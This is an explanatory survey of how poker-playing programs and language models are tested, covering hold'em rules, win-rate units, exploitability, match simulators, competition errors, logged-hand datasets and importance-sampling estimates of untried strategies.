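# Measuring poker agents: simulators, logged hands and competitions as tests of adaptive play

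## Poker, agents and the terms used to score them

A poker agent is a computer program that plays poker by itself, deciding when to fold, call or raise, and by how much. Researchers have written such programs since the 1970s, and more systematically since the 1990s, when a group at the University of Alberta in Canada began studying poker as a problem for artificial intelligence. Researchers mostly test an agent by having it play against its own earlier versions, other programs or people. The newest tests evaluate language models as poker agents. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a dozen other models each play 5,000 hands against a strong poker program.

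Every such test measures how many chips the agent wins or loses. The result depends on the agent's skill, the cards, the opponent, and whether either side was learning during play. A large win over a weak or unchanging opponent can therefore be a poor predictor of how the agent would do against others.

### One hand of hold'em

Poker research usually uses Texas hold'em, most often in its heads-up form, which has exactly two players. A *hand* here means one deal, from the first forced bets to the award of the pot (older papers call it a "game"). The player in the dealer's seat posts a forced bet, the small blind, and the other player posts the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player receives two private cards, the hole cards, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards are then dealt face up (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of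 betting after each stage.

On their turn, a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by increasing it. When there is no bet to match, calling is known as "checking" and raising as "betting". If neither player folds, both show their cards at the end, and the player who can make the better five-card hand from their own two cards and the five shared ones wins the pot. The player in the dealer's seat acts first before the flop and second in every later round. The players swap seats after each hand so that any advantage of position evens out.

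*Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* (Billings, 2006), a doctoral thesis from the Alberta group, follows one hand of *limit* hold'em between two invented players, Alfred and Betty. The rules of limit hold'em fix the size of every bet at one "small bet" in the first two rounds and double that in the last two. The big blind equals one small bet.

Betty, in the dealer's seat, holds the seven and six of hearts. Alfred holds the ace and king of clubs. Betty raises with her middling cards, Alfred re-raises, Betty calls, and the pot stands at six small bets. The flop brings a king, a five and a three, giving Alfred a pair of kings. He checks, hoping Betty will bet. She does, he raises, and she calls. The turn is a ten, which helps neither of them. Alfred bets, and Betty has to decide whether to pay two small bets for a chance at the twelve already in the pot.

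Betty has nothing yet. Any of the four fours among the 44 cards left in the deck would complete a straight. If a six or a seven would also win, she has ten good cards, and calling earns about 1.2 small bets on average, ignoring any betting on the river. If only a four would win, calling loses about 0.7. Only a four beats a pair of kings, but Betty cannot see the kings. She calls, and the river is a four. Alfred bets, Betty raises with the best possible hand, and he calls. The pot is 22 small bets, 11 from each player.

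Alfred lost 11 small bets on a hand that, in Billings's judgement, most poker players would say he played well. Betty might look like a wild gambler to an average player. An expert could take her for a very good player or a poor one, because a single hand is not enough to tell.

In *no-limit* hold'em, a player may bet any amount up to their whole stack. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the research format, in which the big blind is 100 chips and each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. Resetting the stacks makes every hand a new sample of the same game, so testers can average results over thousands of hands. The choice of bet sizes makes the game far larger. Heads-up limit hold'em has just under 10^14 decision points, while the no-limit game has more than 10^160, not far from the 10^170 of Go. As a result, researchers can compute exactly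 how much a strategy could lose in the limit game but can only put bounds on it in the no-limit game.

### What sets poker apart from chess

*Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) proposed poker because the methods that had just beaten the world chess champion were of little use in it. A chess program sees the whole position and can search ahead from it. Before the flop, Alfred sees only his own two cards. Betty could hold any of 1,225 pairs, and he has to act the same way against all of them because he cannot tell which one she has. More cards are then dealt at random three times before the hand is over.

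Some hidden cards are never revealed. If Betty had folded on the turn, Alfred would have won the pot without learning what she held, and he would have had less evidence for judging her next raise. A person or program trying to learn an opponent's habits therefore works from a record that is missing most of the folded cards.

Hidden cards also make deception part of sound play. If a player bets only with strong cards, the opponent can fold to every bet. A good player therefore sometimes bluffs with weak cards and checks with strong ones, choosing at random, so the same cards in the same situation may lead to a bet one time and a check another. As a result, a poker decision often has no single best answer, and two quite different styles may be equally good. An examiner can judge a chess player by comparing each move with a stronger engine's choice, but has to judge a poker player by how often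 they take each action over many hands.

### Units of win rate

An agent's *win rate* is its average winnings per hand against a stated opponent or set of opponents. Three units are common. The Alberta papers on limit hold'em use small bets per hand (sb/hand, where "sb" means small bet, not small blind). Most later research uses thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), which *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) writes as mbb/g, with g for "game". Human players and several language-model benchmarks use big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100).

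In limit hold'em, a small bet equals a big blind, so a win rate of 0.05 small bets per hand (sb/hand) is also 0.05 big blinds per hand. This equals 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand (50 mbb/hand), or 5 big blinds per 100 hands (5 bb/100). *PokerSkill* (2026) gives the direct conversion, 1 bb/100 = 10 mbb/hand. At a table with $10 and $20 bets and 40 hands an hour, this win rate comes to $20 an hour.

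The Alberta group regarded a gain of 0.05 sb/hand over an earlier version of its program as significant. For no-limit play, Moravčík and colleagues say a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/hand (thousandths of a big blind per hand), and Provost and colleagues put strong professionals at around 5 bb/100. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb in one seat and 500 in the other, an average of 750 mbb/hand, so an agent that loses faster than that would do better to fold every hand. The 11 small bets that Alfred lost through bad luck on one river card equal what a professional winning 0.05 sb/hand would earn in 220 hands.

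### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A *strategy* assigns a probability to each allowed action at every decision a player could face. If an agent plays strategy σ against an opponent who plays τ, the agent's *expected value*, u(σ, τ), is the average amount it wins per hand over all possible deals and both players' random choices. A measured win rate is an estimate of this value. The value depends on both strategies, so an agent has a win rate only against a particular opponent.

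The *best response* to τ is the strategy that wins the most against it. An *equilibrium strategy* has the best worst case: whatever the opponent does, it earns at least a certain amount v, the value of the game. John von Neumann proved that such a strategy exists in every two-player zero-sum game, meaning a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In heads-up poker with alternating seats v is zero, so an equilibrium player cannot lose in the long run. The *exploitability* of a strategy is the distance between that guarantee and its own worst case:

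exploitability of σ = v − (the lowest value of u(σ, τ) over all opposing strategies τ)

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. *Exploitation* means winning more from a particular opponent's mistakes than an equilibrium strategy would.

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of all of this. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The only equilibrium strategy is to choose each action a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, this uniform player ties a third of the rounds, wins a third and loses a third, for an average of (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0. A player who always chooses paper scores 1 per round against the same opponent, but loses 1 per round against one who always plays scissors.

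*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes a less extreme opponent, who chose rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. If those frequencies hold, the best response is to play scissors every round, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 25%, for an average profit of 0.35 per round.

| Strategy | Average against always rock | Average against the 25/60/15 player | Average against its own best response |
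|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | −0.45 | −1 |
| Always paper | +1 | +0.10 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −1 | +0.35 | −1 |

The uniform player, which follows the equilibrium strategy, can only draw its matches. Billings reports that it consistently finished in the middle of the table in the International RoShamBo Programming Competition, a rock-paper-scissors contest that attracted more than 50 programs to each edition. Programs that worked out their opponents' patterns finished ahead of it.

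An equilibrium player has more chance to profit in poker than in rock-paper-scissors, because some poker decisions are bad whatever the opponent does. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. An *expected-value mistake* is an action that an equilibrium strategy would never take and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A *frequency mistake* is an action that belongs in the equilibrium mix but that the player takes too often or too seldom. An equilibrium opponent profits from expected-value mistakes without trying to exploit them, but a player loses nothing to it through frequency mistakes. Always playing rock is purely a frequency mistake, and a serious one, but only an opponent who departs from equilibrium can exploit it.

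*StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response to the wrong model of an opponent can be highly exploitable, and even an accurate model can go out of date. For example, a rock-paper-scissors opponent who has played rock 100 times in a row may be setting a trap for round 101.

### Static and adaptive agents

A *static agent* plays a strategy that does not change with what it has seen in earlier hands, while an *adaptive agent* changes its strategy in response to earlier hands or matches. A static agent may bluff at random, as long as the odds stay the same, and it may compute its strategy during play. DeepStack, the no-limit program that Moravčík and colleagues built, recomputes its strategy at each decision, but they still describe that strategy as static because the same situation always produces the same probabilities. GTO Wizard AI, the opponent in the 2026 benchmark, is also static because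 it computes during play but does not adjust to the particular player it faces.

A simple adaptive agent for rock-paper-scissors counts the opponent's choices and plays the best response to their frequencies so far. Deviation-Based Best Response, a method in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, starts more cautiously. It plays an approximate equilibrium for a set number of rounds while it collects observations, then uses them to exploit the opponent and updates the counts as it plays. An agent that counts only frequencies can miss patterns in the order of play. If an opponent repeats rock, paper, scissors in strict order, each choice appears a third of the time, so the counts don't reveal the pattern, even though an agent that tracked the order could win every round.

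### Why the best play depends on the opponent

In poker, the most common reason to adapt is that opponents bluff at different rates. Billings and colleagues give the example of a player deciding whether to call on the river when the pot holds $100 after the opponent has bet $20. A player with a 20% chance of having the better cards wins $100 one time in five and loses $20 the other four times, so calling makes $4 a hand on average. If the pot held only $60, the same call would lose $4 on average.

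Now suppose the player holds a *bluff-catcher*, meaning cards that beat a bluff but usually lose to an honest bet. The chance of winning is then roughly the share of the opponent's bets that are bluffs, and with $100 in the pot the call breaks even when that share is one in six. Against an opponent who bluffs too much, with bluffs making up 30% of these bets, calling earns $16 on average, while against one who bluffs too little, at 5%, it loses $14. Both opponents are playing badly, but the player should call the first and fold to the second.

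A static agent that always calls here makes $16 from the first opponent and loses $14 to the second, while one that always folds makes nothing from either. Only an agent that can tell the two opponents apart makes the $16 and avoids the loss. But if a tester's *field*, the set of opponents over which an agent's score is averaged, contains only the first opponent, the agent that always calls will score as well as the one that can tell them apart. And if the first opponent notices the calls and stops bluffing, always calling will lose money against that opponent too.

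### The programs

A handful of programs recur in the evidence on how to measure all this.

- Loki and its successor Poki, from Alberta, choose their bets mainly by hand-written formulas and adjust them with a model of each opponent.
- PsOpti, whose public version goes by the name Sparbot, is a static Alberta program that approximates an equilibrium strategy for heads-up limit hold'em.
- Vexbot, also from Alberta, is adaptive: it records how an opponent bets and what cards the opponent shows, and searches for the most profitable reply.
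- Hyperborean played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, a contest between programs, with a strategy computed in advance on a simplified version of the game.
- Slumbot, by Eric Jackson, won the last of those competitions in 2018 and also plays a static strategy computed in advance.

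## Simulators and matches between versions of one program

Two poker agents need a third program, the simulator, to run their match. It shuffles and deals the cards, shows each agent what it may see, enforces the rules, moves the chips and keeps a record. The Annual Computer Poker Competition released the simulator it used, which it called the "dealer". The competition has ended, but Provost and colleagues used its rules, blinds and stacks for their 2026 benchmark.

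### One match, step by step

To start a match, a tester gives the dealer a match name, a file that defines the game, the number of hands, a seed and the players' names. The example in the program's instructions is a match of 1,000 hands of heads-up limit hold'em, with a seed of 0 and players called Alice and Bob.

The game file sets the number of players and betting rounds, the blinds, who acts first in each round and how many raises the rules allow. For no-limit games, it also sets each player's starting stack, which resets at the start of every hand.

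The simulator shuffles using a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed produces the same cards in the same order. A tester can therefore rerun a match after a crash, or replay the cards with the seats exchanged (a duplicate match). To get new cards, the tester has to supply a new seed.

The dealer then opens one network port for each seat, 16177 and 48777 in the example, and waits for the agents to connect. The agents are separate programs, possibly on other machines, that communicate only with the dealer. They have no access to the deck or each other's cards.

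On an agent's turn, the dealer sends it a description of the hand as seen from its seat. The agent returns the same text with its action added at the end, according to a *Glossary of Terms* for software built around the dealer. The 2026 benchmark uses a wordier message that contains the agent's two cards (the opponent's are blank), the shared cards, the pot, both stacks, every action so far, the legal actions and the smallest and largest bets allowed. In its notation, "b200, b800, c" means that one player bet 200, the other raised to 800 and the first called.

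Simulators differ in how they handle actions that the rules forbid. *PokerKit* (Kim, 2023) describes a Python library that verifies that each action is legal before carrying it out. An illegal action produces an error and leaves the hand unchanged, so the person running the match has to decide whether to ask the agent again, fold its hand or disqualify it. The poker simulator on CodinGame, a programming-contest site, replaces invalid replies with legal actions. It turns a $500 bet from a $400 stack into an all-in bet and an unintelligible reply into a fold. It does not correct legal blunders, such as folding when checking is free.

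The dealer also enforces time limits. Its example settings are 10,000 for each response, 600,000 for any one hand and an average of 6,000 per hand over the match. If the unit is milliseconds, these limits are ten seconds, ten minutes and six seconds. In 2017 a newcomer to the Annual Computer Poker Competition's forum asked for help with the error "seat 1 ran out of time". Many language models would also run out of time. In the 2026 benchmark, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting needed 636 hours for 5,000 hands, or more than seven minutes a hand.

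At the end of a hand, the dealer works out who has the better cards and awards the pot. The players swap seats before the next hand. The dealer logs the hands in one file and the messages it sent in another. *ACPC Dealer*, a Ruby wrapper for the program, also keeps the agents' replies. If a result looks odd, the messages show what an agent knew when it acted.

### Open toolkits

Researchers can now choose among several free toolkits. PokerKit implements the rules, and users supply the agents. It covers 16 common variants of poker and lets users define their own. It can also automate tasks such as posting blinds and collecting bets, so that users need to program only the betting decisions. Kim replayed televised hands at about 847 per second on a laptop processor. At that speed, applying the rules to 25,000 hands takes about half a minute, and nearly all the time in a real test is spent computing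 the agents' decisions.

*OpenSpiel* (2019), from DeepMind, Google and the University of Alberta, provides rules for many kinds of games, along with learning algorithms and evaluation tools. Its poker games include Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one betting round, and Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds. Both are small enough for a computer to calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly. The *open_spiel Documentation* lists viewers that draw a game's tree and its strategies. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* shows how to start Kuhn poker in a ready-made container with a single setting.

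RLCard is a toolkit for reinforcement learning in card games. It includes Leduc, limit and no-limit hold'em, along with games such as blackjack and mahjong.

### When the dealer decides the result

A fault in the simulator can change who wins. In February 2016, *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest* (Spice, 2016) reported that Baby Tartanian8, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, had come first on total winnings in that year's heads-up no-limit hold'em competition but only third in the instant runoff. The instant runoff removes the agent with the lowest winnings and rescores the rest until one is left.

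The third-place result was a mistake. The organisers had run additional matches with new seeds to separate the top four agents. In August, Waugh (2016) explained in *ACPC 2016* that he had generated 64-bit seeds, while the dealer was designed for 32-bit ones. As a result, every additional match used the same sequence of cards.

Because those matches reused the same cards, a strategy that happened to suit them would do well in every match. Adding matches made the margin look more certain without averaging out the luck of the deal. Waugh put the effective sample size for comparing the top agents at two, "in a sense".

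After the organisers replayed the matches with different cards, Baby Tartanian8 ranked first, Slumbot second and Act1 third, and the differences were statistically significant. Baby Tartanian8 had moved up from third, as San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* (2016) also reported. The dealer program had given no warning of the fault, which a member of the poker research community noticed six months after the first announcement. Waugh then added an error message to it. Comparing the first few deals in each log would have caught the problem.

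It was the second such correction in two competitions. In 2014 the chair set the wrong blinds for two-player limit hold'em, and the Annual Computer Poker Competition had to correct the results it had announced.

Testers also have to decide whether to count hands affected by technical faults or misclicks. *The First Man-Machine*, from the University of Alberta, covers a 2007 match in which the program Polaris played the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. The organisers discarded a few hands because of technical faults, and another because Laak had folded a king and a nine by clicking the wrong button. They removed each of these hands from both sides of the duplicate match. Removing the misclicked hand makes sense if the aim is to measure Laak's poker skill.

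### What a language model's score belongs to

Language models make mistakes of their own, but these count towards the score. Provost and colleagues found that the best model in the March 2026 benchmark, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, misread roughly 2% of its hands. It mistook two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse. Most of these errors began before the flop and persisted through the hand.

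The notation may cause some of these errors. The benchmark writes the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades as "Qd9s", while "Q9s" is poker shorthand for a queen and a nine of the same suit. In all five suit errors that Provost and colleagues print, the second card is a spade, so the text ends in the same "s" that players use for "suited". This would not explain errors where a suited hand is mistaken for an offsuit one, but spelling out the suits might remove some of the mistakes without changing the model.

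Correcting the misreadings would probably not remove most of GPT-5.3's losses. The model lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands and misread about two of those hands, so each misreading would have to cost eight big blinds on average to account for the whole loss. Provost and colleagues think these errors explain only part of it.

The rest of the prompt also matters. It described each model as an expert player facing GTO Wizard, a program that approximates an equilibrium, and called for one or two sentences of reasoning and a legal action. A model told that its opponent folds too often might play quite differently. The score therefore applies only to GPT-5.3 with this prompt and message format.

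OS Poker, a ladder run by Softmax, compares prompts. Its server sends each player's prompt to Claude along with the cards. The benchmark by Provost and colleagues instead kept the prompt fixed and changed the model. Neither design measures how well a given model would play with the best prompt for it.

The tested system also includes any memory the model has. The 2026 prompt described only the current hand, so a model could not learn its opponent's habits from earlier hands. A model that is allowed to keep notes between hands can adapt to its opponent, but its score then also depends on what it is instructed to write down, how much space it has, and whether anyone erases the notes before the next match.

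Finally, the tester needs a *fallback action* for replies that the simulator cannot use. Results for the benchmark's simplest players indicate roughly how much each choice would lose. Against GTO Wizard AI, always folding lost about 65 bb/100, always checking or calling lost 241, and always going all-in lost 381. Suppose a model that normally loses 16 bb/100 gave unusable replies in 5% of hands, and the fallback played those hands from start to finish. Its score would fall to about −18 with folding, −27 with checking or calling, and −34 with going all-in. The all-in fallback would put the benchmark's best model below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored −31.

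A fallback can also hide a failure. When OS Poker has no login credentials for the language model, scripted players take every seat so that the match can finish. This helps with testing the software, but the result is not a language model's score. A log should record which actions came from the model and which from the fallback.

### New versions against old ones

The easiest opponent to arrange in a simulator is an earlier version of the same program. It is always available, plays fast and stays the same from one test to the next. If the new version differs in only one component, the tester can attribute a gain to that component. Changing one part of Poki often had unforeseen effects on the others, so the Alberta group ran hundreds of these internal experiments.

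Billings, Peña and colleagues (1999), in *Using Probabilistic Knowledge and Simulation to Play Poker*, tested three changes to Loki in this way. One replaced fixed betting rules with probabilities of folding, calling and raising. Another used such probabilities to update Loki's estimate of the opponents' cards. The third added simulation. Before acting, the program dealt its opponents plausible cards, played the hand to the end 500 times for each option, and chose the option that won the most on average.

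Each test put two copies of the new version at a table with eight copies of the old one. The simulator played 2,500 different deals ten times each, for a total of 25,000 hands, and rearranged the seats so that every player held every set of cards once. Replaying deals is only fair if the programs remember nothing from earlier replays, so a program that learns from each hand must be reset between replays or tested another way.

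The new betting method won 0.025 ± 0.007 small bets per hand, and the new card estimates won 0.023 ± 0.0125. Together they won 0.044 ± 0.024, close to the sum of the separate gains. The effect of simulation was harder to measure because the results varied more, but it seemed to add at least 0.05.

Billings and colleagues warned that such results could mislead because the two programs in each test were so similar. They therefore tried the first two changes together at a more varied table, where some players entered many pots and others few, and some bet often while others mostly called. The improved version of each style did better than the original by an average of 0.050 ± 0.049 sb/hand, an uncertainty almost as large as the gain. More varied opponents made the test more realistic but the results noisier, and the group estimated that a mixed table might need five times as many trials as a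 uniform one.

This variety came from changing the settings of one program. Billings says the range of styles was still much narrower than among people, and that an internal experiment can often establish only how the versions rank against each other. Chess programmers had already complained about the "myopia" of self-play. The problem is worse in poker because the right play depends so much on the opponent's style. A program that beats every normal opponent may still lose to an erratic opponent who plays worse than any of them.

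### Loki and Poki against people

The Alberta group could check the results of its internal matches against games with people, because its programs had played for years on a poker server on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an early chat network. The games used play money, but the server kept each player's winnings from one session to the next. Anyone could join the introductory tables, where play ranged from wild to fairly normal. Players had to win a set amount to reach the higher tables, where most people took the game seriously and a few were professionals.

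In 1998 the first versions of Loki with simulation beat the regular version by 0.10 ± 0.04 sb/hand in internal experiments, twice the gain that the group regarded as significant. They also did better at the introductory tables, winning 0.13 sb/hand compared with the regular version's 0.08. But in the advanced games they lost slowly, while the regular version at least broke even. Later versions of Poki were much stronger but showed a similar pattern.

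| Opponents | Regular version (sb/hand) | Version with simulation (sb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Loki, introductory IRC games | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| Loki, advanced IRC games | break-even or better | slow loss |
| Poki, introductory IRC games | +0.22 | +0.19 |
| Poki, advanced IRC games | +0.09 | about 0 |

Billings attributes the early success mainly to aggression. The simulating versions bet and raised a lot, and the older programs they played in the internal tests were too timid and folded hands they should have played. Strong human players online soon adjusted.

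The simulation method encouraged this style. If it slightly overestimated the chance of a fold, raising could look like the best option every time, and the program would raise constantly. Suppose the program has worthless cards and can bet 2 small bets into a pot of 6. If it expects the opponent to fold 30% of the time, betting appears to earn 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = +0.4 small bets on average. If the opponent really folds 20% of the time, the same bet loses 0.4. The 1999 version also chose the more aggressive option when two looked equal.

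An internal experiment was unlikely to expose this error. The simulation predicted opponents' actions largely from the program's own betting rules, so its predictions were probably more accurate for a near-copy than for an unrelated opponent. The constant raising made money against copies that folded too often.

A different explanation fits the later Poki results at the introductory tables, where the two versions won almost the same amount. Weak players make only so many mistakes, and Billings thinks both versions were already winning nearly as much from them as anyone could, which left little room for a better program to do better. At the advanced tables, though, the regular version was ahead by about 0.09 sb/hand.

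The group also ran a website where people played at tables with several computer players, most of them cautious. The regular version won 0.13 sb/hand there, and the simulating version won 0.08. Another simulating version kept three models of each opponent and used whichever had predicted that opponent best. It won 0.12, 50% more than the version with a single model, so some of the simulating version's weakness came from how it predicted its opponents rather than from simulation itself.

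Online games have a serious drawback as a test because nobody controls who plays. A program may win more this month than last because its opponents are weaker, and a better new version may lose to regulars who have studied the old one. A program's reputation also affects its results. Earlier versions of Poki had played conservatively, and many people needed several hundred hands to realise that the simulating version was raising with much weaker cards. Until then, some of its winnings came from opponents expecting it to play like the earlier versions.

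Collecting enough hands also takes a long time. The group usually waited for at least 20,000 hands, which could take several weeks, before interpreting a result, and the players could change in the meantime. Billings warns that the website results could have been quite misleading after 5,000 hands, or even after 15,000.

The internal experiments kept the opponents constant, but those opponents were too similar to one another. Opponents in the online games varied much more, but there was no experimental control. Billings used both methods and still found it worthwhile to have a master player review hundreds of the program's hands for bad decisions. This was slow, but a reviewer can spot a bad call even in a hand the program won.

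## What can be learned from logged hands

Without any new play, a tester can use a log of old hands to review the hands, check predictions about an opponent, build an agent that imitates a strong player, or estimate how a strategy would have done in hands it never played. Which of these is possible depends on what the log contains.

### Three kinds of log

A log from one player's view contains the betting, the shared cards and that player's own cards. It includes the opponent's cards only if the hand reached a showdown. Such logs are enough to measure how often an opponent bets, calls or folds in a given situation, but they are a poor guide to the cards the opponent held when taking those actions, because the hands that reach a showdown are not a representative sample.

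Suppose an opponent raises on the turn 100 times, 60 times with a strong hand and 40 times with a draw, a hand that needs one more card to become strong. The draw misses 32 times, and each time the opponent folds on the river. If the other 68 hands all reach a showdown, the log will contain 60 strong hands and 8 completed draws. Draws made up 40% of the raises but only 12% of the hands shown, so a player who relied on the shown hands would fold too often to this opponent's turn raises. The cards behind successful bluffs can also be missing, because a player who wins the pot with a bet does not have to show them.

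A complete log contains everyone's cards, including the folded ones. Competition organisers can produce one because the dealer program knows the whole deck. With it, a tester can find out which hands an opponent raised with and estimate how much of a result was luck. But the log contains only the action each player took. If an agent bet, the tester can't tell whether it always bets there or does so one time in five.

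The third kind of log adds those probabilities for at least one of the players. The file need not contain them if the agent is static and the tester still has the program, because the tester can run it on each logged situation to get them. People cannot supply such figures. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describe matches between professionals and Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit hold'em. They knew how likely Pluribus was to take each action, with the cards it held and with any others it could have held, but had no such numbers for the professionals. A tester needs these probabilities to estimate the score of an untried strategy by reweighting logged hands.

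### Public collections

The oldest large collection comes from the IRC poker server where Loki and Poki played. According to *Michael Maurer's IRC Poker Database* from the University of Alberta, Maurer's program Observer monitored the games from 1995 to 2001 and logged more than 10 million hands. Because Observer was a spectator, it presumably recorded private cards only when players showed them.

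The competition logs are much larger. *A Dataset of Poker Hand Histories* (2025) contains 341 million hands of limit hold'em and 279 million of heads-up no-limit hold'em played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition between 2009 and 2017. The no-limit total includes repeated copies of many hands from the later years, and counting each hand once leaves about 161 million. Many of these come from duplicate matches, so they are not all separate deals.

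The collection also has 21.6 million hands played on six online poker networks in July 2009, and the 10,000 Pluribus hands that Brown and Sandholm published. The files use a plain-text format from *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (Kim, 2023) that both people and programs can read.

### Predicting, imitating and reviewing

The Alberta group used logs to test models of its opponents. Billings describes a small neural network that predicted whether a player would fold, call or raise next. Its nineteen inputs included the number of players left in the hand and whether the opponent's last action had been a raise. The group trained such networks on games against people online, in one case on only a few hundred hands from a single opponent. It measured accuracy by cross-validation, training a network on part of a player's record and comparing its predictions with what the player did in the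 rest. A few inputs mattered for most opponents, while others hardly mattered at all.

This test does not require the hidden cards, so a log from one player's view is enough. The predictor's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. If an opponent folds 80% of the time, a predictor that always answers "fold" is right 80% of the time without having learned anything useful. If the opponent is learning, the tester should hold out the most recent hands. A random split would train the predictor on some hands that came after the ones it has to predict, which is impossible in a real match.

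An agent can also learn to play from logged hands. *A Memory-Based Approach to Two-Player Texas Hold'em* (Rubin and Watson, 2009) describes Sartre, an agent built from the logged hands of the version of Hyperborean that won the 2008 limit competition. Sartre stores just over a million of Hyperborean's decisions, each with the betting so far, a category for Hyperborean's hand (such as "one pair") and a category for the shared cards (such as "flush possible"). When Sartre has to act, it finds the entries that match its situation on all three and chooses each action as often as Hyperborean did. If Hyperborean raised in 70 of 100 matching entries and called in 30, Sartre raises 70% of the time.

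Rubin and Watson then had Sartre play 36,000 hands against FellOmen2, which had tied for second place in 2008. Sartre lost by about 0.058 small bets per hand, whereas Hyperborean had beaten FellOmen2 by about 0.024. One reason was that the categories grouped quite different hands together, and another was that many situations were missing from the log. In one match, Sartre found no similar entry for 357 of its 3,769 decisions on the river, so it checked or called. An imitator's own mistakes can make this worse by taking it into situations that the original avoided.

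Sartre won about 0.15 small bets per hand against BluffBot, a weaker program that had come second in 2006. Sartre might have seemed an excellent copy if it had not also played FellOmen2.

Hyperborean was at least a suitable player to copy, because its strategy was static. The log of an adaptive winner would mix replies tailored to different opponents, so an agent that copied the averages might end up with a blend that the winner never used against anyone.

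People can look for faults in logs by reviewing single hands, as the master player did for Poki, or by counting actions over thousands of hands. Some faults only appear in the counts. When Provost and colleagues charted how GPT-5.3 played each pair of hole cards in the big blind, they found that it re-raised only with the very best hands and called with almost all the others. Each re-raise looks sensible on its own, but together they make it easy for an opponent to know when to fold.

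A reviewer with a complete log also has to guard against hindsight. The reviewer can see Betty's straight when Alfred calls her last raise, but Alfred could not, so the reviewer has to judge his call only on what he knew at the time.

### Scoring a strategy that never played

After an agent has played 10,000 hands against an opponent, its programmers may want to know whether a different strategy would have won more. *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008) shows how to estimate this from the hands already played, without playing another match.

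Importance sampling is a standard statistical method that gives more weight to the logged hands that the new strategy would have produced more often, and less weight to the others. The probability of any particular hand is the product of two parts. One is the probability that the agent takes the actions it took. The other covers the cards and the opponent's actions. If the opponent plays the same way against both strategies, the second part is the same for both and cancels out. The weight of a logged hand z is then

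w(z) = (probability of the agent's actions in z under the new strategy) ÷ (probability of the same actions under the logged strategy)

and the estimated win rate over n logged hands is

(1/n) × [w(z₁)V(z₁) + w(z₂)V(z₂) + … + w(zₙ)V(zₙ)]

where V(z) is the amount the agent won in hand z. The tester needs to know both of the agent's strategies but nothing about the opponent's.

For example, take 100 hands in which the agent made one decision, to bet or to check. The logged strategy bets 20% of the time, and the new one would bet 60% of the time. Suppose the agent bet in 20 of the hands and won 3 big blinds on average, and checked in the other 80 and won 0.5. Its actual average was (20 × 3 + 80 × 0.5)/100 = 1 big blind per hand. Each hand with a bet now gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each hand with a check gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimate for the new strategy is

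(20 × 3 × 3 + 80 × 0.5 × 0.5)/100 = 2 big blinds per hand.

The estimate is right on average, provided that the logged strategy has some chance of taking each action the new one might take. But it is noisier than a real match, because 20 hands are weighted to count as 60. If the agent lost 10 big blinds in one of them through bad luck, that hand counts as a loss of 30.

The weights become very large when the strategies differ a lot, because a hand's weight is the product of the ratios at all the agent's decisions. With four decisions like the one above, a hand in which the agent bet every time has a weight of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The new strategy would bet all four times in about 13% of hands, but the logged one does so in only 16 hands out of 10,000. The estimate for that 13% is then based on only 16 hands, so two or three unlucky river cards could determine it. If the logged strategy never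 takes a particular action, weighting can't make up for the missing hands.

Bowling and colleagues reduced this noise by considering all the cards the agent could have held in a logged hand. An opponent cannot see the agent's cards, so if the agent had made the same bets with different cards, the opponent would have been just as likely to respond in the same way. One logged hand therefore contains information about many others. For every pair of cards the agent might have had, the tester works out what it would have won with the same betting, then adds up these results after weighting each one. The weight is the probability that the new strategy bets that way with that pair, divided by the sum of the logged strategy's probabilities of betting that way with each possible pair.

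A simple example shows why this helps. Suppose the agent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and the opponent calls every bet. After a bet, the strong hand wins 5 big blinds and the weak one loses 5. The logged strategy bets 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones, while the new strategy would bet 60% of each. With the basic weights, a logged bet with a strong hand contributes 5 × 0.6/0.8 = 3.75, and one with a weak hand contributes −5 × 0.6/0.2 = −15. Strong hands are four times as common among the logged bets, so the contributions average zero, but only over many hands. If the tester considers both possible holdings each time, every logged bet contributes (5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0, which is the correct average.

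The tester can also add versions of the logged hands in which the agent folds earlier. The log contains the opponent's actions up to the fold, and the opponent's later actions no longer matter.

Bowling and colleagues tested these methods on a million hands of limit hold'em between two Alberta programs, S2298 and PsOpti4. They used S2298's hands to estimate how well S2298 and two other programs, CFR8 and Orange, would do against PsOpti4. The table gives the typical error of these estimates for a 1,000-hand match, in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand).

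| Method | S2298, which played the hands | CFR8 | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic weights | 161 | 1,988 | 669 |
| All cards the player could have held | 133 | 270 | 272 |
| The same, with earlier folds and a luck correction | 56 | 80 | 77 |

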